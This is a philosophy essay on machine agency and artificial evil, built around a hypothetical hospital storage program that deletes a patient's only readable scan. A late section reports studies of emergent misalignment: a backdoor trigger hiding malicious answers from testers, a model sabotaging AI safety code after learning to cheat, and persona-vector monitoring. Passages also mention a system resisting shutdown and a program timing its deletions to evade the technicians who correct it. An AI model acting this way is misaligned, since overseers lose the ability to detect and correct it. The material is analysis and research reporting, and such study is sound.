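A designer has intentions and nature has none, but that difference alone does not seem to excuse a designed agent. Suppose the atoms that Diana put together in Mary to make Ernie had instead come together there by chance. This second Ernie would reason exactly as the designed one does, and it would be strange to blame him but excuse the designed one. A more promising difference is how much of an agent's behaviour the design explains. Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally making or altering something so that it has a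 function, and he requires the function to explain a reasonable amount of what the thing does. Altering one gene to protect a future child from cancer is not design in this sense, because the child's resistance to cancer explains very little of her later conduct. Dogs, which people have bred for particular purposes over many generations, are a borderline case.

This measure fits Courtenage's exception for abstract designs. The 20% target explains nearly everything that versions A and B do. It would explain much less about a program that kept a file because a court might need it and later decided it was being too cautious.

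Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial people programmed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. Such a servant could reflect on its desires but would almost certainly never choose another career. Chomanski calls this manipulative because the programmers have reduced its realistic options to one. Maciej Musiał argues that intentionally designing an artificial person is always manipulative. Mark Walker instead objects to designing one to be a servant. This view seems more accurate, since a designer who gave a machine many interests and the ability to weigh them would not restrict its choices in the same way.

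### Making and maintaining oneself

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, have a different objection, which would apply even to a machine that nobody had designed. They start from the account of minimal agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues published in 2009, on which a system is an agent only if it meets three conditions:

- **Individuality:** it produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
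- **Normativity:** what it needs in order to keep going makes some things good for it and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to these norms, so it is the source of what it does.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces its parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous. When it swims towards more sugar, it changes its surroundings to suit its own needs. A patient whom a nurse turns over in bed also benefits, but she has not acted, because the movement did not come from her.

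According to Barandiaran and Almendros, habits can sustain themselves in a similar way, because acting on a habit strengthens it. A person's habits together form an identity with norms beyond survival, such as a philosopher's wish to write well. This suggests that a machine without a metabolism might qualify as an agent if it developed a way of life and sustained it through its own activity.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models clearly fail two of the three conditions and partly fail the third. A model lacks individuality because people create it and keep it running. It is also unclear whether the agent would be the text going in, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The model lacks norms of its own because nothing is at stake for it, and the measure of error that guides its training comes from outside.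 They accept that the structure of its output reflects human purposes, since it learned from text written by people with purposes, but they deny that the model acts purposefully.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less firm about interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until someone prompts it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans. Engineers add similar aids, including stored memories, written plans, checks on earlier output, software tools and other models to work with. The system's own output then affects what it does next, so Barandiaran and Almendros accept that it becomes more of a source of its behaviour.

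Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence about norms is out of date. They say that a model detects its mistakes only when someone prompts it to look, but the agent that Gervais and Nay set to build a web server repeatedly ran into faults and tried new ways round them without prompting. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the agent detected failure only by the standard in its instructions. Their case is stronger when it rests on where that standard comes from than on whether the machine detects its own failures.

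Functionalists can reply that the source of the standard doesn't matter. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that language models are agents. A person who reads that it will rain takes an umbrella without having seen any rain. A model without a body, which hasn't seen any either, could read the same forecast and tell her to take one.

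Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, instead argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. An observer can tell them apart from their surroundings, they use computing resources to change those surroundings, and they pursue goals such as reducing errors. This reply weakens the conditions, because Longin describes the norms as ones that a system generates for itself but counts a goal that programmers gave it. Popa similarly uses the 2009 account to credit AI systems with minimal agency, requiring only that a system act according to some goal or norm. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that the norm has to be the system's own.

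A functionalist would do better to reject the conditions than to claim that machines already meet them. A hunger striker acts for a reason even though she endangers her survival, so an agent's reasons need not serve its survival. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that she is protecting her identity as someone who stands up for a cause. But if a commitment can be part of what an agent maintains, they need to explain why a machine could not have a commitment without a body to keep alive.

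On Fourie's account, a system that resists being switched off does so to finish the task that people gave it, so its resistance does not show that it has a stake in its own existence. For a bacterium, by contrast, sugar is worth pursuing only as a way of staying alive. To imitate this, the hospital could commission a storage program that had to earn money to pay for its own electricity and would be lost for good if it failed to do so. A full disk might then be bad for the program as well as the hospital, but managers would have little reason to want such a program, and patients would have even less.

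### What a designer could aim at

A designer who can't settle these arguments can still decide which of the abilities associated with agency a system should have. Dung describes agents by five dimensions, on each of which a system can score higher or lower:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks certain states and restores them when something disturbs them. At a high level, it compares the likely outcomes of its actions and does not rely on habit.
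- **Autonomy:** it starts acting without a prompt. At a high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out, supervise or correct what it does.
- **Planning:** it has learned to pursue things for what they make possible later, and can do so over long periods.
- **Intentionality:** Dung uses this word for acting for reasons, which may require both beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

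Dung treats a minimal degree of goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that moved entirely at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent. The other dimensions can vary independently. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has little efficacy but may score highly on everything else.

The table uses Dung's dimensions to rate both versions of the storage program and a kind of agent now common in software work, in which a language model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The ratings are approximate, especially for this agent, because such agents vary in how they work and what they are allowed to do.

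| Dimension | Version A | Version B | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at best: it restores free space, but a simple rule predicts this just as well | Minimal: it relies on habit | Probably high: it can change its approach as soon as it reads something new |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it starts by itself but learns only which files staff use | Higher: it has also learned when deletions last | Mixed: it has learned most of what it can do, but usually waits for a person to give it a task |
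| Efficacy | Low: it deletes files unaided, but technicians restore some of them | Higher: it avoids the hours when they do so | From low to high, depending on its permissions and supervision |
| Planning | None: its designers supplied every step | Minimal, if it has learned to value space that will still be free later | Higher: it can carry out tasks that take a person hours |
| Intentionality | None | None: it can use its record of the technicians for only one purpose | Disputed: it can discuss its reasons, but these may not be what moves it |

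On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Version B therefore has more agency than version A. Version B is harder to rank against the tool-using agent. The agent scores higher on planning and probably on goal-directedness, but if it does nothing until someone gives it a task, it lacks the minimal autonomy that both versions of the storage program have. Dung says ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy because it responds only when prompted.

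An engineer could remove this obstacle by setting the agent to check the disks every hour and decide for itself whether anything needs doing. Similarly, giving it permission to delete files would raise its efficacy. Neither change would alter the underlying language model, so it makes little sense to ask how much agency a model has without also asking what people have connected it to.

High scores on all five dimensions would not refute the arguments against designed agents. Dung's account is deliberately neutral about where a system came from, and he assumes that artefacts could be agents so that he can describe how they differ. Design can still lower a system's scores where it replaces learning. A system is less autonomous if its designer fixed more of its behaviour, and it doesn't count as planning if its designer built in every step. Self-maintenance isn't one of the five dimensions,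 so Barandiaran and Almendros could accept every entry in the table and still deny that any of these systems is an agent.

Longin also thinks that agency comes in degrees, but he places systems on a single scale, from minimal agency to action caused by intentions and beliefs. Between these he suggests a "minimal theory of mind", the ability of young children and some animals to keep track of what others are aiming at without fully understanding beliefs. Version B falls short of this, because it learns when files come back but not that anyone is trying to bring them back. A single scale is simpler to use than five dimensions, but it can't show that one system is ahead of another in some respects and behind in others.

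Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel offer a variant intended for governing AI systems. They keep autonomy and efficacy, but their other two dimensions are the complexity of a system's goals and its generality, the range of tasks it can do. Generality separates the storage program from the tool-using agent more clearly than anything on Dung's list, since the program can only manage files. They leave out acting for reasons, which suits a regulator who needs to know what a system could do while philosophers still disagree about whether it has reasons.

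A hospital does not need a program that scores highly on everything. It could choose one that plans a week ahead and looks for files with no other readable copy, but leaves the final decision on each deletion to a technician. Such a program would have more planning ability than version A but less efficacy. Lower efficacy would protect patients more than any change to the program's intentions, because version A destroyed the scan without having any intentions. It would also give technicians back the chance to correct deletions, which version B took away by moving its deletions to the night.

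## Evil done by machines

Version A destroyed the scan without intending anything. If its act was still evil, then whether an act is evil can't depend on the agent's intentions. Floridi and Sanders defended this view in 2001 and used it to argue that machines can do a kind of evil that is neither moral nor natural.

### Evil as damage

Floridi and Sanders take their model of action from object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that send each other messages. Each object has its own data and its own procedures for reacting. An action is one or more messages from an agent to a patient. A message is positive if it respects or improves the patient's welfare, and negative otherwise. Evil actions are the negative messages that do, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage. The most severe damage is annihilation. Floridi and Sanders prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm"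 suggests a victim with a nervous system.

On this definition, an evil act needs a source and at least a possible victim, although the source may be hard to identify when many programs and people contribute. Nothing evil in itself has to pass from the source to the victim. The storage program sends the same delete command whether a scan's original is intact or corrupted, and the command does severe damage when the original is corrupted only because of the condition of the files.

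It is hard to judge an agent by whether most of its actions or intentions are evil, because nobody can list everything it might do. An observer has to judge the agent over a chosen period, such as a program's first year in a hospital, or predict whether its future actions are more likely to be evil than good.

The definition draws on an old view of evil as a privation, or absence, of good, as disease is the absence of health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) describes two well-known difficulties for that view. Pain is a bad experience in itself, not just a lack of pleasure. A torturer who enjoys his victims' suffering has a desire that a better person would not have, as well as lacking kindness. Some critics think Floridi and Sanders's account neglects suffering. Floridi and Sanders reply that quantum physics does not seem to do justice to chairs and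 tables either. This reply may resolve the difficulty about pain, since pain can damage someone's welfare whatever it ultimately consists of. It does not help with the torturer, because his desire seems to be part of what is evil about his act.

### Four kinds of agent

Floridi and Sanders classify agents as natural or artificial, and as autonomous or not autonomous ("heteronomous"). An artificial agent depends on human beings at least for its first appearance. An autonomous agent has some control over its own states. It senses and responds to its surroundings, and it pursues its goals without others' direct intervention.

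| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | A person, an animal, an extraterrestrial | A robot, an expert system, a computer virus |
| Heteronomous | A flood, an earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from natural autonomous agents that are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from natural autonomous agents that are not responsible, such as animals, and from events such as floods. Artificial evil comes from anything artificial, whether or not it is autonomous. Floridi and Sanders count computer viruses as autonomous, so they would presumably count both versions of the storage program as autonomous too.

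If engineers built a robot that understood morality and chose to commit murder, the murder would count as artificial evil under Floridi and Sanders's scheme, because only natural agents can do moral evil. This is hard to reconcile with their own remark that the nature of the agent should not decide the type of evil. They could avoid the problem by defining moral evil as evil done by any responsible agent, and keeping "artificial evil" for evil done by machines that are not responsible.

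Critics may object that artificial evil is only moral evil, since people build the machines. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution, because people both create it and directly determine how it behaves. Pollution therefore works like a tool, and those who cause it are accountable for the damage. People also create autonomous software, but they do not directly determine what it does. Its makers therefore resemble parents, who may deserve part of the blame for what their children do but do not normally inherit their children's guilt.

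Siponen (2005), in *A Pragmatic Evaluation of the Theory of Information Ethics*, replies that children have more freedom than software and nobody can program a child. Another weakness of the analogy is that parents gradually stop being answerable for their children because the children become answerable for themselves, but Floridi and Sanders deny that software ever becomes responsible. A toddler is a closer comparison. If one fires a gun his father left on the kitchen table, people blame the father more because they can't blame the child. The same applies to pets, which Floridi and Sanders also compare with software.

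Floridi and Sanders add that someone who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for decisions that other people make by tossing it. This argument might help a supplier whose software makes random choices, but it would not help the hospital, which resembles the person who decides to toss the coin. They also say that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, were only indirectly responsible for its win, because it had learned from many games and they could not explain its play in chess terms. But the programmers had built it to win, and people can be responsible for a result they worked towards without being able to explain each step.

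### The reply to Kekes

The philosopher John Kekes holds that evil actions reflect badly on whoever does them. Floridi and Sanders set out his position as four claims:

1. "Evil" applies primarily to actions.
2. An action is evil if it causes serious and morally unjustified harm.
3. If an evil action is "reflexive", it counts against the agent, who is responsible for it.
4. All evil actions are reflexive.

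Kekes calls an action autonomous only if the agent chooses it without being forced, understands its significance, and has judged it better than the alternatives. Many cruel acts are not autonomous in this sense. Someone who grew up among bullies may humiliate people out of habit and never ask himself whether he should. Kekes still wants to hold him responsible, so he rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can" as an excuse. He thinks people can be to blame for acts and vices that they did not control in this way.

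Floridi and Sanders keep the principle but reject the fourth claim. They argue that Kekes has described freedom rather than autonomy, which is only self-regulation and which animals and programs can also have. An autonomous agent may therefore be the source of an evil act without being responsible for it. They call such evil "gratuitous", and their human example is again Oedipus.

This reply succeeds if "evil" means serious, unjustified harm, as the second claim allows. Kekes can answer that harm for which nobody deserves condemnation is a misfortune, and that people need a separate word for what a torturer does. This part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The two sides also disagree in substance about whether someone can deserve blame for what he could not help, but that matters more for the bully than for the storage program, since neither side thinks such a program deserves blame.

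### Weak and strong artificial evil

Floridi and Sanders use "weak artificial evil" for the claim that an artificial agent can be the source of evil, and "strong artificial evil" for the further claim that an artificial agent can be the victim of evil. They borrow the labels from Searle's distinction between weak and strong artificial intelligence, and compare the stronger claim to the environmentalist view that road builders should consider their effect on a rock face in their path. The injured patient illustrates only weak artificial evil. If the program instead corrupted the software that displays scans, a believer in strong artificial evil could say that it had done evil to the software as well as to the hospital.

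Siponen objects that the ethical theory behind this view protects far too much. In earlier work, Floridi gave every "information entity" some right to persist and flourish in its own way, and a computer virus is an information entity. It flourishes by spreading, so an engineer who removes it seems to wrong it. Floridi can reply that the right can be overridden and that the virus damages many other entities. Siponen accepts that deleting the virus could be the lesser evil, but the theory still implies that the engineer has done something regrettable, which few engineers would believe.

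### The entropy ordering

In *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) rank the states of a computer system to determine when a change is bad for a patient that cannot suffer. They call this ranking "entropy". In physics, entropy measures disorder, but their ranking depends on the situation, because the same change to stored files can be an improvement in one setting and damage done by a virus in another.

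An observer first chooses a level function λ, which gives each state of the system a number. Higher numbers are worse. An action *A* leads from a state *x* to a later state *x′*, and its moral quality depends on all the transitions it could produce:

*A* is good if λ(x′) ≤ λ(x) for every transition from x to x′

*A* is evil if λ(x′) > λ(x) for at least one transition

An action that always leaves the number unchanged is "benign". One action is more evil than another if, from every starting state, it leads to a state at least as bad. Like the 2001 paper, these definitions require an evil action to strictly increase the number. The condition printed in Floridi and Sanders's *Entropy-changing actions* also covers equally bad states, so doing nothing would count as evil.

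Suppose free space in the hospital has fallen to 19%. The original scan is corrupted, the backup is readable, and version A deletes the backup, raising free space to 21%. The table applies three possible level functions.

| What the number measures | Before | After | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of free space below 20% | 1 | 0 | Entropy falls |
| Scans with no readable copy | 0 | 1 | Entropy rises, so the action is evil |
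| Bits that differ from what the specification requires | 0 | 0 | Entropy stays the same |

The third function comes from *Virus* (Floridi and Sanders, 1999), which defines entropy as the distance between a computer's actual state and the state it ought to be in. By this measure, a virus that erased the scan would be doing evil, because nobody specified that deletion. But version A was supposed to delete old backups, so its deletion does not raise this kind of entropy. The measure therefore works well for sabotage but misses the damage that a bad specification causes.

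The hospital could combine the first two functions. Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Combining entropy structures*, describe several ways of doing so. If both functions have to agree before one state counts as worse than another, the states before and after the deletion are not comparable, because one number fell and the other rose. The hospital would do better with a "lexical" ordering, which works like a dictionary:

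x′ is worse than x if λ₁(x′) > λ₁(x), or if λ₁(x′) = λ₁(x) and λ₂(x′) > λ₂(x)

If λ₁ counts scans with no readable copy and λ₂ measures the shortage of space, no gain in space can make up for losing a scan. Space matters only when the number of lost scans stays the same. The formula in the 1999 text lets λ₁ decide ties, so λ₂ never has any effect. The strict inequality here corrects this.

### One bad transition

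An action is evil if it increases λ in even one possible state, whether or not that increase ever happens. If λ counts lost scans, an ordinary delete command is evil, because in some possible state the file it deletes is the only readable copy. The command would still be evil in a hospital that had used it for years without losing anything. This criterion is harsher than Floridi and Sanders's later moral threshold, which an agent violates only by what it actually does.

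This strictness is reasonable for engineers who want a guarantee. If the programmers add a check that another readable copy exists, they can try to prove that no transition increases the number of lost scans, and they can use any counterexample to find what needs repair. But the proof covers only what λ measures. Deleting one of two good copies does not increase the number of scans already lost, although it leaves the hospital one disk failure away from losing that scan.

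The ordering also leaves out two requirements of the original definition, that the damage be severe and that it be unnecessary. Any increase in entropy is enough to make an act evil, however small, and the test for evil doesn't compare the deletion with alternatives such as deleting old letters or buying another disk.

The level function also shares a difficulty with the moral threshold, since people have to decide what is bad before they can choose either. *Breaking a windscreen* (1999), another part of Floridi and Sanders's discussion, describes a child who throws a stone through the windscreen of a car at a rubbish tip. The child has increased entropy if the windscreen has value as an intact object, but has reduced it if the windscreen matters only as material for recycling, because breaking it then helps. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but the moral conclusions are opposite.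 Floridi and Sanders call their treatment naive and admit that they would judge an accidental breakage differently from a deliberate one.

Floridi and Sanders warn that their notion of entropy risks becoming circular without a prior view of what is good and bad in a system. In *Conclusion*, Floridi and Sanders (1999) describe their contribution as separating the ordinary judgement used to choose an ordering from the rigorous reasoning that applies it. This separation is useful. For example, a hospital board could decide whether patient safety comes before storage, then ask engineers to prove that the program respects that decision. But the 2001 paper's claim that mathematics can determine artificial evil is true only after people have chosen the ordering.

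### Is it all negligence?

Floridi and Sanders give two everyday examples of artificial evil. In one, traffic delays an ambulance and someone dies. In the other, a computer monitor restarts during an operation because its software is incompatible with other programs, and the restart puts the patient at greater risk. They think calling such events "bad luck" or a "technical incident" merely admits ignorance.

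Siponen sees human failings instead. The ambulance crew could perhaps have taken another route, and whoever developed the monitor's software seems not to have tested it enough. He worries that the new category will encourage the old excuse of blaming "the computer", as an office might after sending someone the wrong tax bill. He also rejects the argument that teams of programmers make responsibility hard to trace, because teams also build cars and aeroplanes, which nobody considers moral agents.

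His diagnosis fits the storage program as described so far, because the hospital let it erase medical records without checking the originals, but it does not fit every possible case. Suppose the programmers had included a check, tested it on a million files and hired another company to look for faults, and the check had still failed because of a rare combination of scanner, file format and disk error that no reasonable expert would have predicted. More testing might have found the fault, but that is true of almost any fault. People are negligent only if they omit precautions they should have taken, so some harm from machines involves no negligence.

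Floridi and Sanders would call this remainder artificial evil, but it may shrink as knowledge grows, as they say natural evil does. The first unpredictable failure of the check may be nobody's fault, but a second is negligence if the hospital read the report and changed nothing. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, developers have had little excuse for being surprised when agents in a hacking test attack a real company.

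New kinds of software will keep behaving in unexpected ways, so there may always be cases of evil done by machines. The category is most useful as a reminder to look for a fault in the program even when nobody was careless. It does not determine who should pay, because the law can require a hospital to compensate a patient even if nobody is proven to be at fault.

### Moral factors

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a way to describe what artefacts do without calling them moral agents. A moral factor is anything that helps determine a moral outcome or influences how people behave morally. It is positive if it helps uphold a moral principle and negative if it helps violate one. It is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect, and accidental otherwise. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor for safe driving, while a pothole that slows cars down is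 an accidental one. Oil that a vandal pours on the road is an intentional negative factor.

Brey uses these terms to study whole networks of people and things in order to redesign them. In the hospital, the relevant principle might be that doctors should have the records they need. The technicians' habit of restoring files is an intentional positive factor. The corrupted original, the deletion program and the lack of any check connecting them are accidental negative factors. Listing these factors helps managers find several places to intervene. It does not excuse anyone, because Brey assigns responsibility only to people.

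He thinks that redefining "moral agent" to include artefacts would obscure an important difference: people can reason with a driver, but they can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. Siponen similarly says that others must be able to discuss and negotiate with a responsible agent, which he thought excluded all software. A user can now argue with a language model about whether to delete a file, and the model may change what it does. That does not make the model responsible, but the ability to hold a discussion no longer separates people from every machine. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for systems that can weigh moral considerations but cannot be responsible.

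Neither term fits version B well. It weighs no moral considerations, so it is not a quasi-moral agent. Brey's definition makes it an accidental factor, like the pothole, because nobody meant it to defeat the technicians. Unlike the pothole, though, version B would change its hours if the technicians changed theirs. Managers who thought of it as an ordinary accident might reschedule the technicians and expect the problem to go away. Brey could solve this by also distinguishing factors that adapt to people's attempts to control them from factors that do not.

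### Evil in the narrow sense

Calling a deletion by a program evil in the narrow sense puts the program in the same moral category as torturers, but calling it evil in Floridi and Sanders's sense does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the narrow sense only to moral agents and what they do, because that sense involves moral condemnation. Philosophers disagree about what else narrow evil requires, but the main candidates are harm, wrongdoing, culpability, motive and feeling.

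A machine can do serious harm, as both versions of the program have. Some philosophers think evil does not always require actual harm, because a failed attempt to poison a city could also be evil. But an attempt requires an intention, so the other requirements for evil matter more if harm is not one of them.

Harm becomes wrongdoing when someone violates a moral requirement. A surgeon who removes a leg to save a life does great harm but no wrong. The hospital did wrong if it failed in its duty to protect the records. Whether the program did wrong depends on whether it can have duties, and a program that cannot represent a patient probably cannot have them.

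Culpability is even harder to establish. In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), Claudia Card defines evils as intolerable harms that culpable wrongdoing foreseeably produces. The storage program foresaw nothing, but a language model might be able to predict that a deletion would injure someone and explain why that would be wrong. That would remove the excuse of ignorance, though the model might still have the excuse that its training left it no real choice.

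Kekes thinks that evil acts come from malevolence, while Card allows for many motives, including good ones. On Card's view, an official who lets patients die to keep his hospital within budget could do evil without wishing anyone ill. Version B has no ill will either, but it differs from the official, who knows about the patients and disregards them. Eve Garrard thinks that evil acts come from one particular kind of motivation, which partly explains why people react to them with horror. The scan's deletion may horrify the patient's family. If they learn that the program had no information about patients, they will probably feel horror at what happened to her and direct their anger at the hospital.

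The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that an evil act is a wrong act that the agent enjoys. A machine that cannot feel could not do evil in this sense, however many people it killed on purpose. But the definition also seems to clear an official of evil if he organises a massacre and feels only boredom, so it is a weak basis for treating machines as a special case.

Some philosophers would abandon the narrow concept of evil, partly because calling people evil suggests that they have fixed characters and can't reform, which encourages others to lock them up or execute them. This concern applies less to machines, since engineers can often change a program's dispositions, and erasing it may wrong nobody. Calling a program evil is more likely to cause injustice by leading people to overlook whoever installed it.

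### A character written to be evil

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has tried to give a computer a definition of evil precise enough to follow. According to Scientific American's *Are You Evil?*, under his working definition an evil person plans a morally wrong action without prompting from anyone else, whether or not the plan succeeds, and hopes to cause others considerable harm. The definition also requires that, if the person examined their reasons for the plan, those reasons would either prove incoherent or show that the person knew the action was wrong and regarded the harm as good.

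In 2005, Bringsjord's team created a character called E to meet this definition. E began as a program that answered questions, but the researchers later made him look like a young man with dark stubble and placed him in a virtual world. They based one scripted interview on a case described by the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck, in which parents gave their son the gun that his older brother had used to kill himself. The researchers programmed E to treat himself as the giver and then asked him to justify the gift. E answered that the boy wanted a gun and E had one, so he gave it to the boy.

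The argument is chilling because E's reasoning leaves out the brother's death, which any decent person would see as an overwhelming reason against the gift. The storage program also does not take account of the most important reason against what it does, but it has no record of that reason, whereas the researchers gave E a story in which he ought to have noticed the reason against the gift.

E depicts an evil person, as a novel might, but is not evil himself. No boy received a gun, and because the researchers supplied E's beliefs, he does not meet the condition that nobody else prompted the plan. In *Toward a Formal Definition of Evil*, Bringsjord says only that he intended E and another character, Arnie, to "possibly instantiate" the definition. Even so, E shows that a program can satisfy a description of evil reasoning without harming anyone. Version A does no such reasoning but can still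 do great harm.

### Malice that nobody wrote

Language models can develop something like E's character without anyone designing it. Jan Betley and colleagues described this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about hatred, violence or power.

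The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human interests, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave users dangerous advice. Misaligned answers were less common on a broader set of questions. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

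In a control experiment that bears directly on motive, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This copy showed almost no misalignment. The code was equally dangerous in both sets of examples, so the difference came from whether the assistant appeared to be betraying the user. In a further experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It then gave malicious answers mainly when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger could easily have thought the model harmless.

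Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2025 in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but was far less likely to misbehave elsewhere. A plausible explanation for both results is that models learn from human writing how different kinds of character behave. Training a model to deceive users would then strengthen the pattern for a deceitful character and bring out other behaviour typical of it, while training a model to break a rule with permission would not have this effect.

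Runjin Chen and colleagues located such a pattern inside two smaller models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They started from a short description of evil as actively trying to harm, manipulate and cause suffering to people out of malice and hatred. A language model turned the description into five pairs of instructions, one in each pair asking for evil behaviour and the other for the opposite, together with 40 questions. The researchers used half the questions to find the pattern, by subtracting averages of internal activity much as in the work on emotion vectors:

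evil vector = mean activity when evil − mean activity when not evil

They kept the other 20 questions for testing. Adding the vector to the model's activity made its answers more malicious, according to a second model that scored them from 0 to 100. For evil and two other traits, flattery and making things up, the more training moved a model along the trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). However, adding the evil vector during training made the finished model less evil. The researchers compare this to a vaccine, because supplying the malice from outside means that training on bad examples does less to make the model itself malicious.

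"Evil" in these experiments is a score for what a model writes. The description used for scoring is close to Kekes's malevolence, so the score concerns motive and does not measure actual damage, culpability or felt hatred. Other language models assign the scores, and they may misclassify a villain's speech in a story as a threat. As with Claude's emotion vectors, the pattern might represent an evil character without the model being one.

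There is some reason to take the malicious answers more seriously than E's script. Nobody wrote them, they occur in response to many unrelated questions, and Anthropic's model acted on a similar disposition by sabotaging code. If a model of this kind managed the hospital's storage and deleted the scan to hurt the patient, it would have done serious harm, and its motive would at least resemble malice. People could still dispute whether it was culpable, because its motive came from how people had trained it. Anyone who knew about the results and put such a model in charge of medical records would have much less of an excuse.

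A hospital could use an evil vector to monitor a language model for signs of malice, but a low reading would not show that the hospital's files were safe. A well-meaning model with version A's instructions might delete the same scan while its reading stayed low. The hospital would also need to check the files themselves, for example by counting scans with no readable copy, which would reveal the loss whatever the model's motives.

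## The problem of evil when the creator is human

Anyone who puts a program in charge of medical records accepts a risk that it will do serious harm. Religious believers have long had to explain why God took a similar risk by creating people who can do evil. The programmers could give some of the same explanations, but these work differently when the creator is neither all-powerful nor certain to be good.

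### The logical problem of evil

In its logical form, the problem of evil is a charge of inconsistency. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that nobody can consistently believe that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good and that evil exists. The contradiction appears once one adds two rules: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* also brings in God's knowledge. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

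1. God is all-powerful, so God could prevent every evil.
2. God is all-knowing, so God knows about every evil and how to prevent it.
3. God is perfectly good, so God wants to prevent every evil.
4. Therefore, if God exists, there is no evil.
5. Evil exists.
6. Therefore no such God exists.

A believer can avoid the conclusion by giving up one of the claims about God. Rabbi Harold Kushner gives up the first, and describes a God who cares about people's suffering but lacks the power to stop it. Most believers want to keep all three claims, so they look for a reason that would justify a good God in allowing evil. In the encyclopedia's example, a mother is not cruel when she lets someone hurt her baby daughter with a needle to protect the girl against polio. If God has a reason of this kind, the third premise is false, because a good being need not want to prevent evils it has good enough reason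 to allow.

### Plantinga's defence and Mackie's question

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposes free will as the reason God permits evil. In his view, a world whose creatures freely do more good than evil is worth more than a world with no free creatures. But creatures who are free to do good must also be free to do evil, and God can't give them this freedom and also cause them always to choose well. Plantinga doesn't regard this as a limit on God's power, since even an omnipotent being can't do what is logically impossible, such as make a round square.

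Mackie asks why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. He argues that if someone can freely choose well once, she can do so every time without contradiction. An opponent might reply that a free choice can't depend on the chooser's character, or God would be responsible for it. Mackie answers that such a choice would be random, and that it is hard to see why random choices should be so valuable.

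Plantinga agrees that a world of free people who never do wrong is possible, but he denies that God alone could bring it about, because it depends on what those people choose. He adds that every creature God could have made may suffer from "transworld depravity", meaning that it would go wrong at least once if it were free. In that case, God could create free creatures only by accepting some evil.

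Mackie thinks a choice can be free even if earlier causes determine it, so God could have arranged the causes to produce only good choices. Plantinga denies that such choices are free. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie conceded that belief in God need not be inconsistent, because some evils might be necessary for higher goods, though he doubted that this really solves the problem. He still rejected Plantinga's defence. On that defence, facts about what free creatures would do limit God before any of them exist, and Mackie thought it incoherent that an omnipotent God could be limited in this way. As Pereboom explains, a defence in Plantinga's sense offers a hypothesis only as possible, not as true or even plausible.

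Even believers may find parts of Plantinga's defence hard to accept. On the traditional view, people in heaven can no longer do wrong, yet their lives are supremely worthwhile, which suggests that God could have created something just as good without risking evil. Earthquakes and cancer also don't seem to result from anyone's free choice. Floridi and Sanders suggest that technology could help the believer, because natural evils become moral ones as people gain the power to prevent them, and freedom explains moral evils more easily. But this doesn't explain the earthquakes that killed people before anyone could have protected them.

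### Replacing God with the programmers

The table replaces God with the hospital's programmers.

| Claim about God | Claim about the programmers | Is it true of them? |
|---|---|---|
| God could prevent every evil | They could have prevented the loss of the scan | Yes: they could have made the program check the original |
| God knows about every evil | They knew the program would delete the only good copy | No, but they could have known that stored files sometimes become corrupted |
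| God wants to prevent every evil, unless there is good reason to allow it | They wanted to prevent serious harm, unless there was good reason to allow it | Probably, but nobody can take it for granted |
| Evil exists | The patient suffered serious harm | Yes |

Floridi and Sanders conclude that machines create no new version of the problem of evil, because human creators are fallible, have incomplete knowledge, may be malevolent and may have conflicting aims. Floridi and Sanders are right that there is no contradiction, since the patient's injury is consistent with everything people ordinarily believe about programmers.

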